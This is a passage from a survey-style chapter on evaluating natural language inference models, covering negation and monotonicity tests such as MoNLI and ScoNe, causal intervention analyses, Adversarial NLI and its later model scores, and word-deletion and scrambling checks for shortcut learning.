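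Schlegel, Pavlov and Pratt-Hartmann (2022), in *Can Transformers Reason in Fragments of Natural Language?*, tested the objection directly. Their models had to decide whether all the sentences in a set of 15 to 30 could be true together. For example, "Every artist is a beekeeper", "No beekeeper is a dentist" and "Some artist is a dentist" cannot all be true. A theorem prover, a program that searches for logical proofs, supplied the labels. The researchers fine-tuned RoBERTa, XLNet and ELECTRA on up to 60,000 such problems from each of five fragments, tested them on problems that used different words, and varied how many lines it takes to prove the contradiction. The table shows the models' accuracy on contradictory sets, averaged over the five fragments.

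| Contradictions in the training data | Test: at most 12 lines | Test: at least 42 lines |
|---|---|---|
| mostly short proofs | 93% | 68% |
| proofs of at least 22 lines | 59% | 92% |

The second row is more informative because a model that had learned the logic from long proofs should find short ones easier, yet accuracy on them was only 59%. Schlegel and colleagues conclude that the models fit patterns created by the generating program's settings. As in the controlled splits for numbers and dative verbs, a high score on familiar problems did not predict success when one property changed. Richardson and colleagues changed the words between training and test but not the difficulty, so their results do not rule out this kind of pattern fitting.

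### MoNLI and its negated half

Geiger, Richardson and Potts made a monotonicity test from ordinary text in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*. For their dataset, MoNLI, they took sentences from SNLI's training data and replaced one noun with a more general or more specific one from WordNet, a database of word relations. They used each pair of sentences in both directions:

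- "The three children are not holding plants" entails "The three children are not holding flowers."
- "The three children are not holding flowers" leaves it open whether they are holding plants.

Of the 2,678 items, 1,202 have a "not" that affects the substituted word and 1,476 do not. Half the items in each group are entailments and half are neutral. The three researchers made the items by hand and removed unnatural ones, so odd template sentences cannot explain a failure. Unfamiliar vocabulary cannot explain one either, because every substituted word occurs in SNLI's training data.

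To inoculate the models, they divided the negated items so that no substituted word occurred in both parts. If the parts had shared word pairs, a model could have memorised the label for each pair. The 1,002 training items involve words such as "person", "instrument" and "food", while the 200 test items involve "dog", "building", "ball", "car", "mammal" and "animal". The test is narrow because 152 of its 200 items are about dogs or buildings.

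All models in the table first trained on SNLI. The bag-of-words model adds up word vectors and ignores their order.

| Model | Without negation, before | With negation, before → after | SNLI, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 64.6% | 22.9% → 95.5% | 78.9% → 65.9% |
| BiLSTM | 73.2% | 37.9% → 93.5% | 81.6% → 74.6% |
| ESIM | 86.6% | 39.4% → 96.2% | 87.9% → 56.9% |
| BERT | 94.4% | 2.2% → 90.0% | 90.8% → 90.5% |

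BERT's 2.2% accuracy on the negated items is far below the 50% expected from random choice between the two labels. Its 94.4% accuracy without negation shows that it could identify the more general word, but it labelled the negated items as though the "not" were missing. SNLI has only 38 pairs with a negation in both sentences, so it provides almost no relevant training examples. MNLI has about 18,000, but adding it to the training data hardly changed the result, probably because few of those pairs depend on negation reversing the direction of entailment.

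Inoculation closed about 99% of the gap between BERT's SNLI score and its score on negated items, while lowering its SNLI score by 0.3 points, which is a clear case of Outcome 1. The other three models also passed the challenge test but lost between 7 and 31 points on SNLI.

Passing the test is not very impressive, since even a bag-of-words model scored 95.5%. Every inoculation and test item contains a "not", so a model can pass by always reversing its answer, even when a sentence has no negation. That would lower its accuracy on SNLI, which did fall for the three older models. BERT's SNLI score stayed stable, which suggests that it reversed its answers only for negated sentences. Some of BERT's success may also come from patterns in the data, because a BERT without pretraining scored 62.3% on the test.

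### Swapping states between two inputs

Geiger, Richardson and Potts regarded test scores as weak evidence about how BERT reaches its answers, so they also examined its internal vectors. They compared BERT with a simple algorithm that labels every MoNLI item correctly:

1. Determine the relation between the two changed words, either specific to general or general to specific.
2. If the sentences contain "not", reverse the relation.
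3. Answer "entailment" if the result is specific to general, and "neutral" otherwise.

A classifier could read the relation from BERT's vectors at almost every place they checked. But information can be present in a vector without affecting the answer. To test whether BERT used it, they swapped vectors between inputs, a method they call an interchange intervention:

1. Run BERT on a source item in which "pugs" becomes "dogs", and save the vector at one place in the network.
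2. Run BERT on a negated base item in which "trees" becomes "elms". The right answer is entailment.
3. During the second run, overwrite the vector at the same place with the saved one and let the later layers continue.
4. Compare the answer with the algorithm's. If the vector stores the relation between the words, BERT is now working with "specific to general" in a negated sentence, so its answer should change to neutral.

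If both items have the same relation, the swap should not change the answer. A vector that only disrupts the computation would fail this half of the test.

BERT-base has 12 layers, and the researchers considered three positions in each: the initial [CLS] token and the two changed words. Based on a trial at these 36 locations, they chose the changed word of the hypothesis after the third layer. They then swapped the vectors at that location between all pairs of MoNLI items, about 7 million swaps, and searched for groups of items in which every swap had the predicted effect.

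They found separate groups of 98, 63, 47 and 37 items. BERT behaved like the algorithm on these 245 items, or 9% of MoNLI, which is what "partially" means in the paper's title. The largest group covers only 13 of the dataset's 69 specific words, so the match may hold only within parts of the vocabulary. If every swap were an independent coin toss, a group of more than 20 items would be extremely unlikely. That comparison is generous to the result, though, because BERT probably responds to similar sentences in similar ways.

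BERT may also follow the algorithm on the other 91%. The search was not guaranteed to find the largest group, and the researchers ran the full set of swaps at only one place. BERT might store the relation elsewhere for other items, or in only part of a vector.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, addressed the last possibility. Their method, distributed alignment search, learns which directions in a vector to swap and leaves the rest alone. If *b* is the base vector, *s* the source vector and the columns of *B* are the chosen directions, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others, the new vector is

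*b* + *BBᵀ*(*s* − *b*).

The product *BBᵀ* keeps only the part of the difference that lies along those directions. Training adjusts the directions until the swaps have the effects the algorithm predicts, while BERT's weights stay fixed.

For a BERT trained on MNLI and then MoNLI, they found a perfect match at the front marker in the ninth layer. One set of 256 directions carried the relation between the words, and another 256 carried negation. But the apparent relation consisted of two parts, one identifying the premise word and the other the hypothesis word. Swaps based on this division had the predicted effect 97% to 98% of the time. BERT had thus kept track of which two words were involved, but may not yet have worked out which was more general.

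A rival account, in which the directions encode only the premise word, reached 96% at the same layer as the perfect score. Geiger and colleagues found that the search could partly control the output of a large enough random network, even one that had learned nothing. A high match is therefore much better evidence when rival accounts do clearly worse.

### A second negation

A model that learned the general rule from inoculation with MoNLI should reverse the inference twice when two negations affect the same word. *ScoNe* (She et al., 2023) tests this with six versions of each negated MoNLI item. In each version, the hypothesis makes a substitution such as "racehorse" for "horse". The table gives DeBERTa's accuracy after training on ordinary NLI data and after adding MoNLI.

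| Negations | Example premise, simplified | Ordinary data | With MoNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | The cowboy fell off a horse | 82.0% | 96.2% |
| one, not affecting "horse" | The cowboy did not fear anything, until he fell off a horse | 86.0% | 87.5% |
| two, neither affecting "horse" | The cowboy, who was not old, was not proud of falling off a horse | 81.5% | 99.5% |
| one affecting "horse" | The cowboy did not fall off a horse | 5.0% | 100.0% |
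| one affecting "horse", one not | The cowboy did not fall off a horse, but it was not an important competition | 5.0% | 100.0% |
| two affecting "horse" | There is no way that the cowboy did not fall off a horse | 91.0% | 8.9% |

After training on MoNLI, DeBERTa was not just reacting to the word "not", since it mostly ignored negations that did not affect the changed word. But when two negations applied, it reversed the inference only once and got 91% of those items wrong. Before the training, it had answered them correctly by ignoring both negations. The rule it learned works for the single negation in the MoNLI examples but does not extend to two.

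After further training on items from all six versions, DeBERTa scored 100% on every version, using test sentences with new words. The template objection applies again, because the training and test sentences share the same six patterns.

She et al. also prompted InstructGPT, an early LLM from OpenAI. Its best overall score was 82%, whereas a model that ignored every negation would score about 67%. On items with one relevant negation and no other, it scored 69%. It did better at finishing short stories whose sensible ending depended on a negation, succeeding 92% of the time without examples in the prompt. InstructGPT could handle many negations in a familiar kind of text but still fail when an NLI question tested the same knowledge.

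### Negation in models of 2026

Encoders trained on SNLI still fail on MoNLI. *Not all Negation Cues are Equal* (Tan and Blanco, September 2026) reports that BERT-large and RoBERTa-large each scored 6.0% on the negated test items. Llama 3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters, which had no NLI training, scored 43.5% and 48.5%, close to chance. The encoders scored far lower because they followed a rule that gives the wrong answer on these items.

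To improve the models, Tan and Blanco first trained them on Wikipedia text to predict whether the next sentence contains a negation. RoBERTa then scored between 4.5% and 21.5%, depending on the kinds of negation in that text. Fine-tuning encoders directly on examples from the challenge data helped far more, giving over 99% on several test subsets. These scores left so little room to compare models that Tan and Blanco did not use this method for their main results.

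Some slightly larger LLMs handle simple negation without fine-tuning. In *Polarity Composition Hypothesis*, Doan, Hiraoka and colleagues (2026) gave seven models up to three assumptions and a claim, such as "John did not visit PlaceA" and "John visited PlaceA", and asked whether the claim was "true", "false" or "cannot be determined". With three assumptions, Qwen3-8B was right 98.9% of the time and Phi-4 Mini 89.4%. But four of the seven models scored below 60% when the assumption and the claim described different events.

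Doan and colleagues propose that the successful models compute two things. Let *m* be 1 if the two sentences describe the same event and 0 if they do not, and let each sentence have polarity +1 if it is affirmative and −1 if it is negated. The answer then depends on

*r* = *m* × (polarity of the assumption) × (polarity of the claim),

where +1 means true, −1 false and 0 undetermined. They used distributed alignment search to find directions for *m* and for the product of the polarities, then started from pairs about different events and swapped in new values. Changing one quantity alone produced the predicted "true" or "false" in at most 2.8% of cases for Qwen3. Changing both did so in 92.3% of cases for "false" and 98.5% for "true".

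This supports the idea that the two quantities work together, but the second may not be the product of the polarities. That product always agrees with the answer when the events match, so the directions might simply carry "true" or "false". Also, when Qwen3 received a value from a pair about different events, the swap usually changed the answer even if the product was the same and the answer should have stayed the same.

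The directions came from artificial sentences with "did not", and they worked almost as well for "never" and "failed to". The researchers also tried them on 155 MNLI items, each in four versions, with a negation in neither sentence, either one, or both. Swaps still had the predicted effect on Qwen3's exact answer more than 80% of the time. Qwen3 labelled 80.2% of the individual versions correctly, but it labelled all four versions correctly for only 54.8% of items. None of this tests monotonicity, because the assumption and the claim must describe exactly the same event. For example, "No one visited PlaceA" contradicts "John visited PlaceA", but the proposed formula gives "undetermined".

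Outside NLI, a familiar association can override a negation. *How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested six open models on completing sentences such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a …". The models preferred the right word to the wrong one in only 45% to 58% of cases, compared with 92% to 97% without the "not". Yet adding "not" moved the preference in the right direction at least 95% of the time. Part of the cause was attention in the later layers, which promoted words associated with "amphibian", such as "frog". Blocking that attention, starting from whichever layer gave the best result, raised Llama 3.1's accuracy from 50.5% to 67.8%.

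Newer commercial models make a similar mistake. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) took questions that a model had answered correctly and negated them, as in "What is not the capital of Spain?" GPT-5.6 Luna repeated its original answer 52% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 40% of the time. Models repeated an answer more often when they were more confident in it. Such questions are rare in ordinary text, and a model may treat the "not" as a mistake, so these rates do not predict how often it would mislabel a negated NLI pair.

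## Adversarial NLI, written by people to fool the model

Each test so far targets a weakness that researchers already suspected, such as reliance on word overlap. For ANLI, the dataset from *Adversarial NLI*, crowdworkers were instead free to fool the model in any way they could.

### Three rounds of attacks

The premises are usually passages of several sentences. Each round had five steps.

1. Given a premise and a target label, the writer composes a hypothesis and sees the probability that the model gives to each label.
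2. If the model gets the label right, the writer tries again, up to five times in the first round and ten times in later rounds.
3. If the model gets it wrong, the writer explains why it might have failed. Two other people check the label, and a third decides if they disagree.
4. The development and test sets contain only errors that this check confirmed. The training set also contains the hypotheses that the model labelled correctly, which nobody checked.
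5. The researchers train a new model on the enlarged data and start another round with new premises.

In one item from the third round, a goose runs onto a rugby field and the crowd chants its name. The hypothesis is that the crowd believed they knew the goose's name. This follows from the passage, but the model answered "neutral".

The last column of the table gives the share of hypotheses that fooled the model and passed the check. FEVER is a fact-checking dataset.

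| Round | Model attacked | Premises | Training pairs | Test pairs | Confirmed errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | BERT-large, trained on SNLI and MNLI | Wikipedia | 16,946 | 1,000 | 18.3% |
| 2 | RoBERTa-large, trained on SNLI, MNLI, FEVER and round 1 | Wikipedia | 45,460 | 1,000 | 8.1% |
| 3 | RoBERTa-large, trained on all of these and round 2 | Wikipedia, news, fiction, court and debate transcripts, how-to guides, RTE | 100,459 | 1,200 | 8.6% |

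Writers needed 3.4 attempts on average in the first round and 6.4 in the other two. In the later rounds, the program picked at random each time from several RoBERTa models with different random seeds, so writers could not exploit the quirks of a single model.

In rounds 2 and 3, the model's label differed from the writer's on about 17% of hypotheses, but other people confirmed only half of these as model errors. Writers can easily produce a mismatch by writing a hypothesis whose label is debatable, and this check removed many of those hypotheses.

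The training set is also much less adversarial than the test set. Over the three rounds, 9.5% of the hypotheses, or roughly 16,000, were confirmed model errors. The development and test sets contain 6,400 of these, so only about 10,000 of the 162,865 training pairs (6%) are confirmed errors.

### Accuracy with and without ANLI training

The table gives the test accuracy of large encoders from *Adversarial NLI*. Guessing would score 33%.

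| Model and training data | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT: SNLI, MNLI | 0.0 | 28.9 | 28.8 | 86.7 |
| BERT: SNLI, MNLI, ANLI | 57.2 | 49.0 | 46.1 | 85.6 |
| RoBERTa: SNLI, MNLI | 47.6 | 25.4 | 22.1 | 90.8 |
| RoBERTa: SNLI, MNLI, FEVER, ANLI | 73.8 | 48.9 | 44.4 | 91.0 |
| XLNet: SNLI, MNLI, FEVER, ANLI | 67.6 | 50.7 | 48.3 | 89.6 |

BERT scored zero in round 1 because the test set contains only items that this model got wrong. Selection alone can therefore produce a score far below chance on ANLI, whereas such a score on HANS was evidence of a systematic rule.

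### Whether the test is unfair to RoBERTa

With the same training data, RoBERTa beats BERT by four points on MNLI but scores lower than BERT in rounds 2 and 3, where the writers were attacking RoBERTa models. Phang, Chen and colleagues found the same pattern among 18 encoders fine-tuned on SNLI and MNLI (*Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, 2021). In rounds 2 and 3, most scored at chance, only the largest DeBERTa models did better, and RoBERTa-large scored well below chance. The writers had not attacked this copy of RoBERTa, and its training data differed from that of the attacked models, so they had found weaknesses that fine-tuned RoBERTa models share.

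ANLI therefore makes RoBERTa look weaker than it is relative to other encoders, and Phang and colleagues advise against judging a test's difficulty by the scores of a model used to build it. But nearly all the encoders found the items hard, so this bias explains only part of the low scores.

Their larger experiment concerned adversarial filtering, a different method in which a program trains many weak classifiers on a model's internal vectors and removes the items that most of them label correctly. When they filtered MNLI with a strong DeBERTa model, no encoder scored above 45% on the remaining items, although most had scored between 80% and 90% on the full set. Filtering with a different model changed how the models ranked. MNLI's annotators had also disagreed disproportionately often on the remaining items, so the filter had selected for doubtful labels as well as difficulty.

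ANLI's items could also be odd, since people wrote them under pressure to fool the model. In one item, the hypothesis is that a woman's initials can be rearranged to spell "loam". A RoBERTa trained only on ANLI scored 86.3% on MNLI, about the same as a BERT trained on SNLI and MNLI, which together are almost six times as large. This is some evidence that the data as a whole is not too strange. But most of ANLI's training pairs are ones that the attacked model got right, so the score is weak evidence about the confirmed errors that make up the test sets.

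### A large dose that closed part of the gap

ANLI's training data amounts to a very large inoculation set, about 40% the size of MNLI's training set, although the researchers mixed it with the other data instead of adding it afterwards. By the formula used for the stress tests, RoBERTa closed 61% of its gap in round 1, 36% in round 2 and 32% in round 3, and its MNLI accuracy did not fall. This result lies between Outcome 1 and Outcome 2. By comparison, ESIM closed over 90% of its gap on the word-overlap stress test with just 100 examples.

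The amount of useful adversarial training data may have been smaller than the total suggests. When *Adversarial NLI* compared training sets of equal size, confirmed errors were far more useful than unchecked pairs, and only about 10,000 of the training pairs are confirmed errors. Adding ordinary NLI data is unlikely to help much. Boufouss and colleagues added about 600,000 pairs from MNLI and FEVER to the training data of a model that represents sentences as graphs of simple facts, and its ANLI accuracy rose by 0.6 points.

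Even the part of the gap that RoBERTa closed may not reflect better inference. When trained on the same data but shown only the hypotheses, RoBERTa scored 49.7%, 46.3% and 42.8% in the three rounds. Access to the premise added only about two points in rounds 2 and 3. A hypothesis-only model trained on SNLI and MNLI scored no better than chance, so the useful cues must be specific to ANLI. *Adversarial NLI* concludes that the test items are too hard for the model to do better than it can from the hypothesis alone. Much of the improvement in these rounds could therefore come from new shortcuts. Some of these may rely on the habits of individual writers, since RoBERTa scored 53.7% on the whole test set but 49.7% on items by writers who had contributed nothing to the training data.

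The remaining gap could mean that the encoders were unable to learn these inferences, or that the items were too varied for a training set of this size to cover. In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) reduced the variety by using only ten passages as premises. They collected 20 rounds of hypotheses for these passages, which gave about 700 checked training items per passage. To simplify the labels, they asked only whether each hypothesis was entailed. Researchers then wrote a separate test of about 1,000 items on the same passages, without trying to fool a model.

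The best RoBERTa model scored 84.4% on this test, compared with 93.2% for people. ALBERT, a different encoder, rose from 69.1% to 85.8% after training on the same adversarial items. Accuracy on held-out items had begun to level off by the twentieth round, so many more items of the same kind would probably not have closed the gap with people. This is better evidence of a model weakness than ANLI provides, because the range of subjects was so narrow, but it isn't conclusive, since even one passage allows an endless variety of hypotheses.

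The experiment also compared hypotheses written to fool a model with hypotheses written without one. For the first four rounds, models learned more from the non-adversarial hypotheses, but by the end, models trained on the adversarial ones made 26% fewer errors. Wallace and colleagues suggest that a small set of hard and diverse examples is difficult to learn from, while a large one covers more of the task. None of the training sets improved accuracy on HANS or MNLI, so the gains did not carry over to other premises.

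### Which inferences stayed hardest

In *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset*, Williams, Thrush and Kiela (2020) had a linguist annotate all 3,200 development items by hand to find out what the writers had exploited. This took several hundred hours. The linguist marked each kind of inference a person would need to reach the official label, so many items have several marks. A second expert annotated 200 items and agreed on 92% of the decisions about the main kinds of inference.

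The table gives the share of items of each kind and the average probability that RoBERTa-base assigned to the correct label after training on all three rounds. Assigning equal probability to the three labels would give 0.33.

| Kind of inference | Example | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | RoBERTa-base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | working out that "Guty" is Sammy Gutierrez | 24.5% | 29.4% | 27.5% | 0.31 |
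| Tricky | implied meanings, changed word order, wordplay | 29.5% | 29.1% | 25.6% | 0.34 |
| Reasoning | knowing that lampposts do not move | 58.4% | 62.7% | 63.9% | 0.36 |
| Numerical | calculating an age from a date | 40.8% | 38.5% | 20.3% | 0.37 |
| Basic | negation, comparison, related words | 31.4% | 41.2% | 50.2% | 0.40 |

Williams and colleagues conclude that reference was the hardest kind for the models overall, followed by tricky inferences and reasoning. The differences are modest, and because the kinds overlap, a low probability does not show which kind caused it. Still, RoBERTa-base did best on the kind that includes negation, the subject of many purpose-built tests. It did worst at tracking who or what a sentence refers to, which hardly matters in SNLI's single-sentence premises.

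Numerical items became much rarer in round 3. The new sources are probably the main reason, though the attacked model might have improved with numbers after training on the earlier rounds. Numbers matter in about 40% of the Wikipedia items but only 3.5% of those based on fiction. Between rounds 1 and 2, which both used Wikipedia, the share of numerical items fell by only two points.

Among the reasoning items, the RoBERTa-large model attacked in round 3 did best on those about what is likely and worse on those requiring an outside fact, such as the current year. It did worst on items that the linguist called debatable, which often involve opinions. Debatable items were three times as common in round 3 as in round 1, so the labels may account for some of round 3's difficulty.

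### Scores from 2020 to 2026

GPT-3, then one of the largest language models, did little better than chance on ANLI in 2020. Four years later, Madaan and colleagues tested six open base models on the development set of round 3. With a few solved examples in the prompt, the larger models easily beat a fine-tuned BERT, but none, including Llama 3.1 405B, exceeded 70%. ANLI was the only one of their five NLI benchmarks on which the best models still had such clear room for improvement.

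The most recent results come from Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, who tested eight LLMs in November 2026 without giving them solved examples. The table shows six of them, with fine-tuned RoBERTa models for comparison (base for MNLI, large for ANLI). The ANLI scores are averages over the three test sets.

| Model | MNLI | ANLI |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 87.8 | 56.1 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 88.8 | 51.4 |
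| OLMo 3 32B | 89.3 | 61.6 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 80.7 | 63.6 |
| GPT-4o | 81.5 | 71.4 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 88.9 | 75.2 |
| Grok 4.7 | 71.8 | 77.9 |

The two OLMo models and Qwen3.8 are within half a point on MNLI but 24 points apart on ANLI, so MNLI no longer separates models that differ greatly on harder items. When a program deletes the nouns from the items, models also have fewer clues to the correct label on ANLI than on MNLI.

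Grok 4.7, the only model that reasoned before answering, was also the only one to do better on ANLI than on MNLI. It answered just the first 400 items of each test, so its small lead over Qwen3.8 is uncertain.

Later rounds are still harder for OLMo 3 32B, a model the writers were not trying to fool. With a correction for its general preference for certain answers, it scored 74.0% in round 1, 61.1% in round 2 and 56.8% in round 3. Adding five solved examples to the prompt raised its round 3 score to 60.8%.

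These results strengthen the case that the encoders of 2019 had a model weakness. Without fine-tuning for this test, Qwen3.8 scored 19 points higher than a RoBERTa trained on all 163,000 ANLI training examples, a gain that came from pretraining. Qwen3.8's developers may have included ANLI's public training set in the pretraining data, which would weaken the comparison. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis searched an open collection of pretraining text for the OLMo models and found over 70% of the premises from rounds 1 and 2, which are Wikipedia passages, but under 4% of the longer hypotheses. OLMo's scores are therefore unlikely to come from memorised test items, but the check does not cover Qwen3.8.

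No ANLI scores appear to have been published for Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4, the strongest public models in December 2026. Developers had dropped such tests long before. Madaan and colleagues found that the GPT-3 release was the only major LLM release that included an NLI score. The highest known ANLI scores, between 75% and 78%, therefore probably understate what the newest models can do.

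### How many of the remaining errors are disputed labels

Some of ANLI's official labels are hard to defend. One passage describes the horror film *Toolbox Murders*, a 2004 remake of a 1978 film with the same name. The dataset labels the hypothesis "Toolbox Murders is both 41 years old and 15 years old" as an entailment, which was correct in 2019. A model that calculates the films' ages in 2026 gets 48 and 22, so an answer based on those ages is marked wrong.

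In another item, the premise is that Greg gave all the information he felt comfortable sharing, and the hypothesis is that he gave some of it. The official label is contradiction, because "some" usually suggests "not all". Both people who checked the item agreed with the writer, so the label reflects ordinary usage. But in the monotonicity fragments "all" entails "some", and a model trained on logic problems could reasonably predict entailment here.

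Williams and colleagues' linguist disputed only 2% to 3% of the labels and found about another 3% of the items ambiguous. If the test sets are similar and Qwen3.8 got all such items wrong, they would account for about six of its 25 points of error. The number of doubtful labels may be higher, because the linguist could see the official label, and a label is easier to accept when looking for reasons to support it.

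Data on MNLI and SNLI suggests that careful experts and ordinary readers can judge the same items quite differently. Madaan and colleagues used ChaosNLI, in which 100 people labelled each of about 1,500 items from each source. The most popular label differed from the official one for 32% of the MNLI items and 25% of the SNLI items. Llama 3.1 405B's accuracy on the MNLI items rose from 64.0% to 69.7% when the majority label counted as correct. The model was often nearly perfect on items where people agreed, and did worse the more they disagreed. This fits the finding that all 40 MNLI errors Madaan and colleagues read were open to interpretation.

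ANLI might not follow the same pattern. ChaosNLI does not include it, and the MNLI and SNLI items it does include appear to be harder than those datasets as a whole, so the 32% may not apply elsewhere. Madaan and colleagues also did not read the models' errors on ANLI. Collecting 100 labels per ANLI item would show whether the models' errors fall mainly on items people disagree on.

The closest available figure is how often individual checkers agreed with the writer's label, which was 86.1% in round 1, 84.6% in round 2 and 83.9% in round 3. The rates for SNLI and MNLI are almost the same, at 85.8% and 85.2%. But the ANLI figures must exclude the many apparent errors that failed the check, or they would be far lower. The checkers' votes decided which items stayed, so a new reader would probably agree with the official labels less often. The best models may therefore be closer to an ordinary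 reader's accuracy than the gap of seven to ten points suggests, though the linguist's low rate of objections implies that a careful expert would score well above both.

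## MNLI and ANLI with words removed

Researchers can also look for shortcuts without writing new test items. They use a program to delete or scramble words in an existing test set until a person could hardly answer, then measure how much of the model's accuracy remains. Since the model no longer has two intact sentences to read, that accuracy may come from shortcuts, memory of the test items, or meaning left in the remaining words.

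### What fine-tuned encoders kept

Talman, Apidianaki and colleagues (2021), in *NLI Data Sanity Check*, removed one part of speech at a time from MNLI's test items, its training data or both. The table gives BERT-base's accuracy, which was 83.7% with nothing removed.

| Words removed | From the test only | From training only | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nouns | 69.8% | 80.7% | 73.4% |
| Verbs | 74.0% | 81.4% | 76.3% |
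| Adverbs | 72.4% | 80.2% | 75.7% |
| All but nouns and verbs | 52.9% | 71.1% | 61.3% |

BERT lost only three points on normal MNLI items when all nouns were removed from its NLI training data. Removing adverbs did slightly more harm, although MNLI has 4.5 times as many nouns as adverbs. One likely reason is that the tagging scheme counts "not" and "never" as adverbs.

Some items still make some sense after words are removed. One premise without its nouns reads "To be sure, not all are", and its hypothesis reads "Every single is a." BERT correctly predicted "contradiction", as a person might. But BERT also correctly predicted "entailment" for the pair "The, or Where the?" and "The of saving", even though no reader could work out the relation.

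*How Does Data Corruption Affect Natural Language Understanding Models?* (Talman, Apidianaki and colleagues, 2022) extended the test to RoBERTa-base and eight GLUE tasks. Removing nouns lowered RoBERTa's MNLI accuracy from 87.9% to 72.9%. Talman and colleagues also examined whether RoBERTa might be filling in the missing words, since it is pretrained to guess hidden words. On a paraphrase dataset, it guessed a hidden noun correctly 34% of the time in a normal sentence, but only 15% when the other nouns were missing too. Filling in gaps could therefore explain some of the remaining accuracy, but probably not most of it.

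Accuracy fell much more on ANLI, whose writers tried to fool a model. In the 2021 study, RoBERTa-large fell from 73.8% to 43.7% in round 1, and in the later rounds it fell close to chance, to 36.0% and 32.4%. Talman and colleagues concluded that ANLI is the better dataset, with fewer cues for a model to exploit. But by their counts, the deletion also removes more from ANLI, about 28 nouns from each pair in round 1 compared with about eight from each MNLI pair.

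### Scrambled sentences

Word order affects meaning, so shuffling a sentence should also hurt a model that uses its meaning. *Out of Order* (Pham, Bui and colleagues, 2020) cuts a sentence into chunks of one, two or three words and shuffles them. With three-word chunks, "How can smoking marijuana give you lung cancer?" becomes "lung cancer marijuana give you How can smoking?" On five GLUE tasks with two labels, encoders still correctly answered between 76% and 89% of the examples they had originally got right when the individual words of one sentence were shuffled.

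Results on MNLI are similar. *BERT & Family Eat Word Salad* (Gupta, Kvernadze and Srikumar, 2021) sorted the words of each hypothesis alphabetically, and RoBERTa-base gave the same answer as before for 79% of the items, usually with high confidence. Crowdworkers judged 94% of such sorted sentences meaningless.

In *UnNatural Language Inference*, Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2021) scrambled the words of both sentences in each pair in 100 different ways. RoBERTa-large gave the right label to at least one scrambled version for 98.7% of the MNLI items, but a model guessing at random would almost certainly be right at least once in 100 tries. A more informative result is that when RoBERTa-large had labelled the original pair correctly, it labelled 71% of the scrambled versions correctly.

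Sinha and colleagues selected 200 scrambled pairs that RoBERTa had labelled correctly. Two NLI experts scored 58% and 38% on these pairs. The selection exaggerates RoBERTa's lead over the experts.

They also trained RoBERTa to give all three labels similar probabilities for scrambled pairs. The share of MNLI items with at least one correctly labelled scrambled version fell from 98.4% to 32.8%, while accuracy on normal MNLI items stayed at about 91%. A model would score 32.8% by giving every scrambled pair the same label. MNLI contains no scrambled sentences, so ordinary training doesn't teach a model to treat them differently, but extra training easily does. The extra training used one scrambled pair for every training pair, far more than the small number used in inoculation.

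### Retention

In November 2026, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis repeated these tests on eight LLMs. The models start from different scores, so the two researchers compare the share of above-chance performance that each one keeps:

*R* = 100 × (perturbed score − chance) / (clean score − chance).

"Clean" means the original items and "perturbed" the damaged ones. A model with an *R* of 100 loses nothing, and one with an *R* of 0 falls to chance. In their own run, RoBERTa-base scored 87.8% on clean MNLI and 72.8% without nouns. Chance is 33.3%, so

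*R* = 100 × (72.8 − 33.3) / (87.8 − 33.3) = 100 × 39.5 / 54.5 ≈ 72.

BERT's scores from 2021 also give 72.

Retention becomes unstable when the clean score is close to chance. OLMo 3 7B scored 50.1% on round 2 of ANLI, 17 points above chance, and kept 3% of that margin without nouns. With five solved examples in the prompt it kept 18%, an improvement of less than three points of accuracy.

### Correcting for a favourite answer

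When nouns were removed from MNLI, Muse Glimmer 30B gave the same answer for 96% of the items, up from 63% with intact text. That is almost as high as its rate on RTE. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same answer for 87% of the MNLI items, up from 52%. This repetition lowers raw accuracy even if the model's probabilities still distinguish the items.

Centred accuracy corrects for this. For each kind of damage, the researchers average the model's log probability for each answer over all items. They then subtract that average from the answer's log probability on each individual item and take the answer with the highest result. In this invented example, the model strongly favours "neutral".

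| | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all items | −2.0 | −0.4 | −2.4 |
| This item | −1.1 | −0.6 | −2.1 |
| Difference | +0.9 | −0.2 | +0.3 |

The raw answer is "neutral", because −0.6 is the highest score in the second row. But the model gives entailment a much higher score than usual, so the centred answer is "entailment". The calculation does not use the gold labels.

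The correction can be large. When nouns are removed from MNLI, DeepSeek-V4-Pro keeps 22% of its performance by raw accuracy but 49% by centred accuracy. Centred accuracy measures the information left in the model's scores, not how well the model would perform in practice, because a user would still get the raw answers.

### MNLI against ANLI

The table shows each system's retention in percent. The ANLI figures are averages over the three rounds, and a dash means no figure is available. The RoBERTa row combines results from the base model on MNLI and a large model trained on ANLI.

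| System | MNLI, no nouns | ANLI, no nouns | MNLI, scrambled | ANLI, scrambled | MNLI, no premise | ANLI, no premise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 72 | 24 | – | – | – | – |
| OLMo 3 32B | 70 | 19 | 52 | 2 | 39 | 30 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 68 | 14 | 52 | 2 | 32 | 24 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 63 | 29 | 46 | 15 | 27 | 15 |
| GPT-4o | 56 | 26 | 46 | 26 | 26 | 37 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 | 25 | 42 | 21 | 29 | 33 |
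| Muse Glimmer 30B | 47 | 25 | 32 | 18 | 17 | 32 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 36 | 23 | – | – | – | – |
| Grok 4.7 | 43 | 38 | – | – | – | – |

When nouns are removed, the systems that answer directly keep 36% to 72% of their performance on MNLI but only 14% to 29% on ANLI. Mistral's 36% on MNLI is probably too low, because its provider does not return the scores needed for centring. The next lowest MNLI figure is 47%.

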